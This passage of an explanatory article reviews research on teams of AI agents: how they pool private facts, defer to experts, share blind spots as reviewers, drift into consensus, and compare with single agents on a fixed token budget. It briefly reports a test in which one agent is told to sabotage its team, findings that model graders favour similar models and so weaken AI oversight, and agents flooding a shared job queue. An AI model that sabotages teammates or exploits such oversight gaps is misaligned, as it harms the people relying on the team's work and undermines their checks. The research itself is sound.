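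The same experiments tested whether a fact seems more important when more agents know it. The model that made the final decision saw each fact labelled with the agents who held it. In the classic arrangement, where shared facts are misleading and private ones are helpful, removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The labels gave no information about whether a fact was true or important, because the experimenters had decided who knew what. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the evidence does not cover the strongest models.

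Even when an agent shares the right evidence, the others may cling to their answer. In the mathematical model from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, the critical rate of withheld dissent has a simple formula when nearly everyone starts out wrong. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c, and an agent that has hidden its view then adopts the majority's answer with probability a. Let γ be the rate at which open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones, minus the rate at which it does the reverse. In each round, the number of agents with the right answer is multiplied by

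1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

This is greater than 1 only if c is below γ/(γ + a). For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the right answer can spread as long as dissenters keep quiet less than about 55% of the time.

The researchers ran nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on their own hidden-profile task. Group accuracy was roughly the share of rounds in which members disclosed enough facts, multiplied by how often the group then answered correctly. If members disclose enough facts in half the rounds and the group answers 80% of those correctly, it gets 40% right overall. GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, disclosed more of the decisive facts than the reasoning models did. It made worse use of them but still gained more from discussion overall.

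Human groups, too, can share facts without using them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups with an AI facilitator revealed more private facts than groups without one. But Imel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI facilitator increased sharing without improving the final decision.

### Noticing that one source lies

An agent that always believed a lone colleague would do well on hidden profiles, but anyone could mislead it. Anthropic tested for this danger separately. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

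Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple strategies: trusting every report, and ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best achievable result. As the liar gave false reports more often, accuracy on the route decisions fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic notes that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it can't simply be more trusting than the other models. An agent can notice that honest scouts contradict the liar, whereas in a hidden profile the others usually have no evidence against the lone member's fact, only a different preference. In engineering, an agent can often also check the claim, for instance by rerunning a colleague's test.

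### Using an expert

Sometimes one member simply knows more about the whole problem, and the team would do best to follow that member. Pappu and colleagues studied this with teams of four agents. Each agent answered alone, then the team held four rounds of discussion in random speaking order, and a majority vote on the members' final answers settled the result. To measure how far a team fell short of its best member, they used the relative synergy gap:

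(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

A gap of zero means the team matched its best member. When the score counts errors, the formula becomes (team's error − expert's error) / expert's error.

In two survival exercises, teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. A ranking's error was the total number of places its items were out of position. One agent received an expert's reasoning about every item. On the Moon task, this agent's average error was about 15 when it worked alone, while its team's was about 25. Telling the other agents which one was the expert, and instructing them to adopt its ranking unless they had a clear reason not to, made no difference.

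Pappu and colleagues use the improvement from naming the expert to measure how much of the shortfall came from failing to identify it. They attribute the rest to failing to make good use of an expert the team knew about. On the Moon task, this second failure accounted for almost all of the shortfall. A team in which all four agents had the expert reasoning made an average error of 16.2, so discussion itself did little harm.

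Judging by the transcripts, the agents seemed too willing to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater shouldn't move up the list because the spacesuits controlled temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams that made more such proposals fell further behind their expert (r = 0.55), and teams whose members deferred more did better. An automatic search for better instructions reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, but only by telling agents to copy the expert's ranking by default. The expert alone had an error of 13.6, so discussion still made the ranking worse than the expert's own.

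Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and larger teams fell further behind on all three of the tasks they borrowed from psychology. Compromise may also have an advantage. In a separate test, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the team's results barely suffered. A team that gives every member's opinion similar weight dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. This test had only three runs per condition, though, and included no expert whose advice the team could have diluted.

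### What changes with stronger models

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Each team had four different models, and a different model could be the expert on each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | Best model alone | At least one member right |
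|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exams in many subjects) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 (GPT-5) | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 (o4-mini) | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 (GPT-5) | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 (GPT-4o-mini) | 79 |

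The paper's most striking result is that teams that did not know who the expert was scored 6.3% to 41.1% below a hypothetical team that always picks a right answer if any member has one (the last column). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap is (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or 41.1%. This is a very demanding standard, partly because some of those right answers are lucky guesses. The same team scored only one point below the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

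When Pappu and colleagues told the teams which member was the expert, the gaps shrank to between 3.7% and 24.2%, and teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap, so identifying the expert was the bigger problem there. The paper's general conclusion that teams mainly fail to use experts fits the survival tasks much better than these benchmarks. But the researchers could name the right expert for each question only because they knew the answers, and a real team would have to rely on something like a track record.

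Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, unlike their agents, reliably match their expert once they know who it is. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak, because they ran no human teams and relied on a few studies published between 1982 and 2002. A fair comparison would give people the same briefings and instructions as the agents. Human groups don't always recognise good judgement on their own. Some of Torrance's air crews, for example, overlooked their gunner's right answer. The survival tasks also used two small models from 2024, so the results may exaggerate how badly current agents use a known expert.

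### Whether voting is to blame

If a team has one strong member and three weak ones, a majority vote can discard the strong member's answer even if the discussion went well. Voting may therefore cause the losses that Pappu and colleagues attribute to discussion.

Voting clearly did some harm on the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, teams that voted without discussion scored 14%, less than half of what GPT-5 scored alone. Discussion before the vote raised accuracy on all five benchmarks and doubled the score on this one to 28%, which was still below GPT-5's. A designer who knows that one model is much stronger than the others should probably use its answer instead of counting votes.

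Voting explains less about the other results. In the survival exercises, four fully informed agents using the same voting rule did about as well as a single expert. Li and colleagues calculated their main results by averaging the accuracy of the agents' individual final answers, without a vote. Their agents failed because most of them still gave the wrong answer after the discussion.

### When a team needs to pool knowledge at all

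Giving all the facts to one agent would easily solve almost every hidden profile in these experiments. People divide up reading because nobody has time to read everything, but if four agents each hold 20,000 tokens of notes, one agent can read all 80,000. Dividing the notes only creates a problem that the agents then have to solve by talking.

Some knowledge is harder to put in one place because it may exceed the context window or belong to companies that won't let each other's agents read it. Agents also learn things as they work. Suppose four agents are investigating failed payments, and each reads two million tokens of logs from a different system. They have to pass on summaries, and each must decide what to include before it knows what the others have found. A strange delay in one log may look irrelevant until another agent reports duplicate payments at the same time.

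A record of the discussion can't replace the original findings. When Imel and colleagues let agents talk freely about the HiddenBench tasks, a model that then read the complete transcript did worse than one that received no notes. It would be safer for each agent to write its findings in a shared file before anyone proposes a cause, and to include the relevant log lines so that others can check the findings.

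A model trained on many fields can also supply some of the knowledge a colleague would bring. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which 776 professionals developed product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. Some had access to a GPT-4-based assistant. Compared with the solutions of people working alone without AI, those from pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better, and those from individuals with AI were 0.37 better. Pairs with AI scored 0.39, hardly better than individuals with AI.

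AI also narrowed the differences between the professions. Without it, research specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, whereas people with AI proposed a more balanced mix. The assistant thus supplied some of the breadth that a colleague from the other department would have brought. But the experiment used one-day workshops, and evaluators judged written proposals rather than finished products. An assistant trained on general information about chemistry and marketing also lacks the results of last week's trial at a particular factory unless someone has provided them.

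## Whether extra reviewers catch extra errors

Even when everyone on a team has the same information, a second person may notice a mistake that the first overlooked. Software companies therefore have engineers read each other's code, and designers of agent teams often add agents that review the others' work. A second reader helps less when both readers tend to miss the same things. Even people working separately make many of the same mistakes, and copies of one model may share nearly all of theirs.

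### What a second human reviewer adds

In a formal software inspection, reviewers read the code separately and then usually meet to collect the defects they found. The author then fixes them. Companies pay for this because late repairs are expensive. According to *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, a large German company found that fixing a defect caught in testing cost 14.5 times as much as fixing one caught by inspection.

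*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) followed 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies, where professional developers were building a compiler for telephone-switching software. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) reports that two reviewers did better than one, but four did no better than two. The third and fourth reviewers roughly doubled the effort for no measurable gain. However, the samples were small. Among inspections by a single team, only seven had one reviewer and 13 had four.

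Nobody knows what share of the defects these reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. The standard way to estimate the total is from the overlap between reviewers. If two reviewers find ten defects each and five are the same, each has found half of what the other found, so the code probably contains about 20. But the Lucent reviewers often found completely different defects, which made the method unusable and suggests that each of them missed a lot. That makes the result for four reviewers puzzling, since people who find different defects should find more when there are more of them. Perhaps 13 inspections were too few to show the gain, or people read less carefully when three colleagues are reading the same code.

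Reviewers also raise false alarms. Only 13% of the issues that the Lucent reviewers noted while reading alone were true defects. Of the issues that the teams recorded at their meetings, 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% needed no change. Each additional reviewer adds more of these issues for someone to sort through.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Better evidence on shared mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several people independently write the same program and the versions vote on every output. A mistake in one version does no harm if the others outvote it, so the method works very well if versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions fail independently.

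Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and the versions fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance that two or more fail together is 1 minus this product, minus the chance that exactly one fails. For the students' programs, this is about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight versions failed at once.

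The shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing removes one-off slips but leaves common misunderstandings. If they are right about testing, the bugs that reach a reviewer are often ones the reviewer would also have made.

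Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. An experiment with coding agents has now produced much the same result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked each combination for a program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those passed a million more. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

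Most of this overlap came from one error in geometry. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle about as wide as the row would contain them. Programs from different agent systems shared this error almost as often as programs from the same system. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-system pairs and 55% of different-system pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

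Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. This comparison overstates the benefit because one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Two reasonable programs can outvote a bad third, but voting can't correct an error that two of the three share. Of the groups, 32% still failed on some inputs, compared with 44% of the single programs.

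### Why more copies stop helping

If five reviewers each miss 30% of bugs, and their errors are independent, 0.24% of bugs (0.3⁵) will get past all five.

Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and 20% of bugs are invisible to all of them. Each copy still misses 30% in total, so it must miss 12.5% of the bugs that it is able to see (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). If s is the invisible share and q is the chance of missing a visible bug, n copies miss

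s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but s doesn't depend on n, so the team will miss at least 20% of errors no matter how many copies it adds.

| Reviewers | Bugs missed if all errors are independent | Bugs missed if 20% are invisible to every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |

The top row is the same in both cases, so testing one reviewer can't show how many bugs five will catch. A company also has to measure how often its reviewers miss the same bugs. Adding a weaker reviewer may help more than adding another copy. A reviewer who misses half of all bugs, but independently of the first copy, would lower the team's miss rate to 15%, which no number of copies can reach.

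Real blind spots are rarely this absolute, because a model's output varies from run to run. If each copy has a 1% chance of catching a certain bug, five copies have about a 5% chance of catching it, and 1,000 would almost certainly catch it. Adding copies can therefore overcome some blind spots, but it is expensive and produces many more false alarms. It won't help when every copy interprets the faulty line correctly but gets the geometry wrong.

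### How similar different models' mistakes are

Even reviewers that use different models make overlapping mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

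Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this pattern. Where the key is wrong, two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

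Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The basic form of the measure is

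(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

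The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). An agent that reviewed code with this bias would tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

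Both studies used exam questions and models from early 2025 or before. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but if the trend has continued, their remaining mistakes overlap even more.

### Two different agents against sixteen copies

Adding agents can still help when their errors only partly overlap. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of two to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The agents ran on three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and either voted or debated for four rounds. The table shows the voting results, and the debate results were similar.

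| Team | Agents needed to match 16 copies | Best accuracy at any team size |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16 | 65.5% |
| Copies with different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models with different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Teams of copies stopped improving at about four agents, as we would expect if copies share blind spots. Two agents with different models and personas did slightly better than 16 copies (67.7% against 65.3%). But the figure for copies is an average over the three models, so the table doesn't show how a mixed team compares with copies of the best model. A company that already uses the strongest model available might gain much less by adding a weaker one.

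Personas alone raised the best score by only half a point, which fits the earlier evidence that they add no knowledge. They added more than five points when the models also differed, which is harder to explain. Perhaps a persona makes a model more likely to use a different method, which helps only if the model is good at that method.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how many distinct lines of reasoning a team produced. Their measure represents each agent's text as a direction in space and calculates how many different directions the team covers, from 1 if all the texts are alike up to the number of agents. On a set of science questions, voting teams of copies scored 1.20, copies with personas 1.35, different models 1.25 and the fully mixed teams 1.52. Personas therefore made the texts more varied than different models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different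 models. Agents that sound different may still make the same mistakes, so a designer who judges variety by reading the transcripts could easily be misled.

### Copies that make the same choice

Similarity also causes trouble when there is no error to find. Anthropic asked 30 agents, all started at once on the same model, to build a game together. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the program, and named it "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that compiles itself. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

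A choice that is reasonable for one agent can be disastrous when all of them make it. In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that asked for a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. People would presumably have flooded the queue too if they were impatient enough, but some would have asked less often or taken a break. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often different models.

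### Agreement without evidence

Agents can also become alike by watching each other. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had groups of up to 1,000 agents choose between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random choice. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, but groups running on the more capable models often became unanimous.

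In nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed one formula:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of agents who favor the first option minus the share who don't, and β is how strongly agents are pulled towards the majority. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents favor the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the majority barely keeps its lead. If β is 3.75, an agent chooses it 82% of the time, and the lead grows until everyone agrees. For 1,000 agents to become unanimous, β must be about 3.5, and larger groups need a higher β.

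For most models, the pull weakened as groups grew, which limited how large a group could be and still agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limits to a failure of perception, in which agents recognise a strong majority in a group of any size but find a slight one harder to detect as the list of choices gets longer.

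The experiment involved no correct answer, memory or reward. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says it shows that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number. The groups often failed even though no agent had a stake in the number, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time. Larger groups failed more often.

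Agents reviewing code could follow an early majority that formed by chance. If 1,000 reviewers approve a change after seeing each other's verdicts, their unanimous approval may be little more reliable than the first few opinions. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026), a follow-up study by De Marzo's team found that groups of individually well-behaved agents can agree completely on a wrong decision.

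### Making the errors less alike

Using different models is the remedy with the most direct evidence, but the gain depends on which models are used and how the team handles disagreements. Suppose two reviewers share a blind spot and miss a bug, but a third, running on another model, notices it. A majority vote would dismiss the warning. The team would do better to investigate any bug that even one reviewer reports and test whether it is real, though this takes more work when most reports are false alarms.

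Keeping reviewers apart until they have given their verdicts prevents them from following a chance majority, and it seems to work for people too. In an experiment that Porter and Votta describe, 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers first read a document alone. Some then met to discuss it, while others read it again by themselves. Those who read it twice found more defects, because the second reading turned up more new ones than the meeting did. Meetings were still useful for weeding out false alarms, so a team of agents could review separately and discuss only what to do about the findings. A fresh copy of the model that has not seen the earlier discussion also avoids adopting its assumptions. But it has the same weights as the copy that wrote the code, so if the model gets the geometry wrong, the fresh copy will too.

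Copies of a model can find different bugs if they look in different places. Anthropic assigned separate agents running Mythos Preview to particular sections of 15 open-source projects, where they found 21 security vulnerabilities. A team of 45 agents on the same model, which could choose where to look and shared a forum, found 266 using about four times as many tokens. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the team missed nine that the model was capable of finding. Roughly half of the vulnerabilities the team found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents, which explains much of the difference in the totals. Within the assigned sections, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

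Assigned critics may help for a similar reason, provided the assignment tells them what to do. Porter and Votta report an experiment in which 23 teams of three people inspected software requirements. Some reviewers got a checklist, some got no method, and others got a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, with a different class for each member of the team. Reviewers who used the procedures found more of the defects they were looking for and no fewer of the rest, while checklists were no better than no method. Agents in the hidden-profile experiments also did much better when a procedure required each of them to give a reason against the leading answer. These results suggest replacing "you are a sceptical reviewer" with an instruction such as "trace every path on which this function can return without setting a value", although a critic that looks in the right place can still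 fail to recognise the bug.

An automatic verifier, such as a test suite, can avoid the shared blind spot altogether because it doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the code, but it needs enough tests. The worst groups of three in the experiment by Ron and colleagues failed on 419 inputs in a million. An error that rare has about an 8% chance of being caught by 200 random tests (1 − (1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰) and a 98% chance with 10,000. Adding tests therefore keeps helping after adding copies of the model no longer does, and it is usually much cheaper.

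Tests also need to contain the right answers. Engineers sometimes avoid working these out by running two versions of a program and assuming that the output is correct whenever it matches. Knight and Leveson warned against relying on this, because two programs with the same fault can produce the same wrong output. Similarly, an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If it wrongly treats the smallest circle around three points as always passing through all of them, its test will require this and the faulty program will pass. A proof checker is much more reliable because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, but someone still has to state correctly what the program should do.

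## Teams against single agents on a fixed budget

Sharing facts, debating answers and reviewing work all use tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams justify these extra tokens in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, giving the same tasks to single agents and to four kinds of team. Their December 2025 preprint covered 180 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one of four benchmarks. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and its conclusions are more cautious.

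### What a fair comparison holds constant

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams, keeping the task prompts, tools and total computing budget the same and varying only the model and the way the agents were connected. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Without these controls, if a developer replaced a single agent with a team of three and the share of tasks solved rose from 50% to 60%, the gain could come from a more detailed prompt, a search tool that the single agent lacked or three times as many tokens.

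The budgets were probably less equal than this suggests. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning at an average of 4,800 tokens per task, which is very little. But their settings limited a single agent to ten steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total. The reported successes per thousand tokens also imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. If so, the extra computing may explain some of the teams' gains, and their losses can't be due to a lack of it.

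### Five arrangements

A single agent does every step itself and remembers all of them. Each team had three workers, and the teams differed in who could talk to whom.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Turns per task | Messages per turn | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | 7.2 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody | 11.4 | 0 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Every worker with every other | 26.1 | 0.41 | 47.7% |
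| Centralised | A lead agent with each worker | 27.7 | 0.39 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent with each worker, and some workers with each other | 44.3 | 0.24 | 45.2% |

In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a final step combines their results without comparing them or taking a vote. The poor results of these teams are therefore weak evidence about majority voting. In a decentralised team, the workers debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus. In a centralised team, a lead agent divides up the task, reads the workers' reports and can ask them for more work, for up to five rounds. A hybrid team does the same but also lets workers consult each other.

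Exchanges grow with the number of workers times the number of rounds, so three workers need nine exchanges for three rounds of debate and up to 15 for five rounds under a lead. In practice, all three kinds of team that communicate exchanged about 11 messages per task (turns multiplied by messages per turn). Hybrid teams took 60% more turns than centralised ones but exchanged no more messages. On the same budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110.

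Turns also rose faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. However, when they tried teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The right size evidently depends on the model and the budget.

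### Which tasks gained

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and arrangements, but results varied widely between benchmarks (see the table of success rates).

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
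| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Financial questions divide naturally into separate parts. To assess a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. A single agent working through these sources in turn covered less of the material. Centralised teams solved 80.8% more of these tasks than single agents, and even independent teams did far better than one agent.

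In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into a grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one worker research the recipe and another check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third worker did anything useful. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. This result shows the harm of dividing work that shouldn't be divided. A sensible manager would have given the whole job to one worker, and a lead agent with the judgement to do the same should lose much less.

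Dividing a task by specialty doesn't help much either if one agent can easily take in all the information. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared a single agent with a team whose members handled telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning for a simulated Mars rover. The single agent used far fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

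### How errors spread

If a worker in an independent team misreads a company's revenue of $30 million as $3 million, nobody checks the figure before it goes into the answer. A lead agent, or the other workers in a decentralised team, might notice that the figure conflicts with another worker's report.

The transcripts fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues counted how often agents failed to use a needed fact they had already established. The rate was 24.1% for independent teams, about the same as for the worst single agents, but only 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Communication also creates errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These were rare in centralised (1.8%) and decentralised (3.2%) teams but common in hybrid ones (12.4%).

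In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post for Google Research, Kim and Liu (2026) write that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so the teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high.

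A lead agent's review is therefore useful, but it can't turn a weak team into a strong one. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams, strong workers under a weak lead did slightly better than weak workers under a strong lead in all three model families. With GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, for example, they scored 21% against 19%. A lead that runs on the same model as its workers probably spots a missing fact or a contradiction more easily than a mistake it would have made itself.

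### Why gains shrink as the single agent improves

Kim and colleagues found that teams were unlikely to help once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. There is a simple reason to expect some such threshold. Let P be the share of tasks that a single agent solves, r the share of its failures that teamwork would rescue, and b the share of its successes that teamwork would spoil. The team's gain is

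r(1 − P) − bP,

which is positive only if P is below r/(r + b). If teamwork rescues 20% of failures and spoils 24% of successes, the break-even point is about 45%. A team that spoiled only 5% of successes would help until the single agent solved 80%. So the threshold depends on how well the team works, and there is nothing special about 45%.

The study's own estimate comes from a regression. Leaving out smaller terms, adding agents changes performance in proportion to

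0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is now the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above or below the average. This reaches zero at 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to 45%. But the first number is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 45%. The second number was −0.408 in the original preprint, so the effect looked much stronger before Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks.

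The evidence for this saturation is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest in their revised preprint, where they call it their most robust finding. Teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents, and that result passes their strictest test, which allows for having only six benchmarks. But the claim that extra agents help less when the single agent is better rests on a different regression term, which doesn't pass (p = 0.105).

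On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). A combination apparently counts as a gain if any of the four team arrangements beat the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash counts as a gain because its independent team solved 20% of tasks and its single agent solved 15%, a difference of one task out of 20, although two of its other teams solved only 5%. With so few tasks, luck also makes the rule look better than it is, because a single agent that scores low by chance is easier for a team to beat than one that scores high by chance.

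Some of the differences are too large to be luck. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a centralised or decentralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and between 30% and 55% in teams. I expect that teams will generally help most where a single agent does poorly, but how well the work divides seems to matter more. Single agents had success rates between 31% and 35% on three other benchmarks, but the best teams gained 28 percentage points on Finance Agent, three on BrowseComp-Plus and less than one on Terminal-Bench.

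### Choosing an arrangement in advance

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement will perform. Its inputs are the language model's general ability, the number of agents, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and measurements of each arrangement, such as its extra turns and messages. In the published version, the statistical model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations the researchers held back from the fitting. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and a version using only the language model's ability was right 54% of the time.

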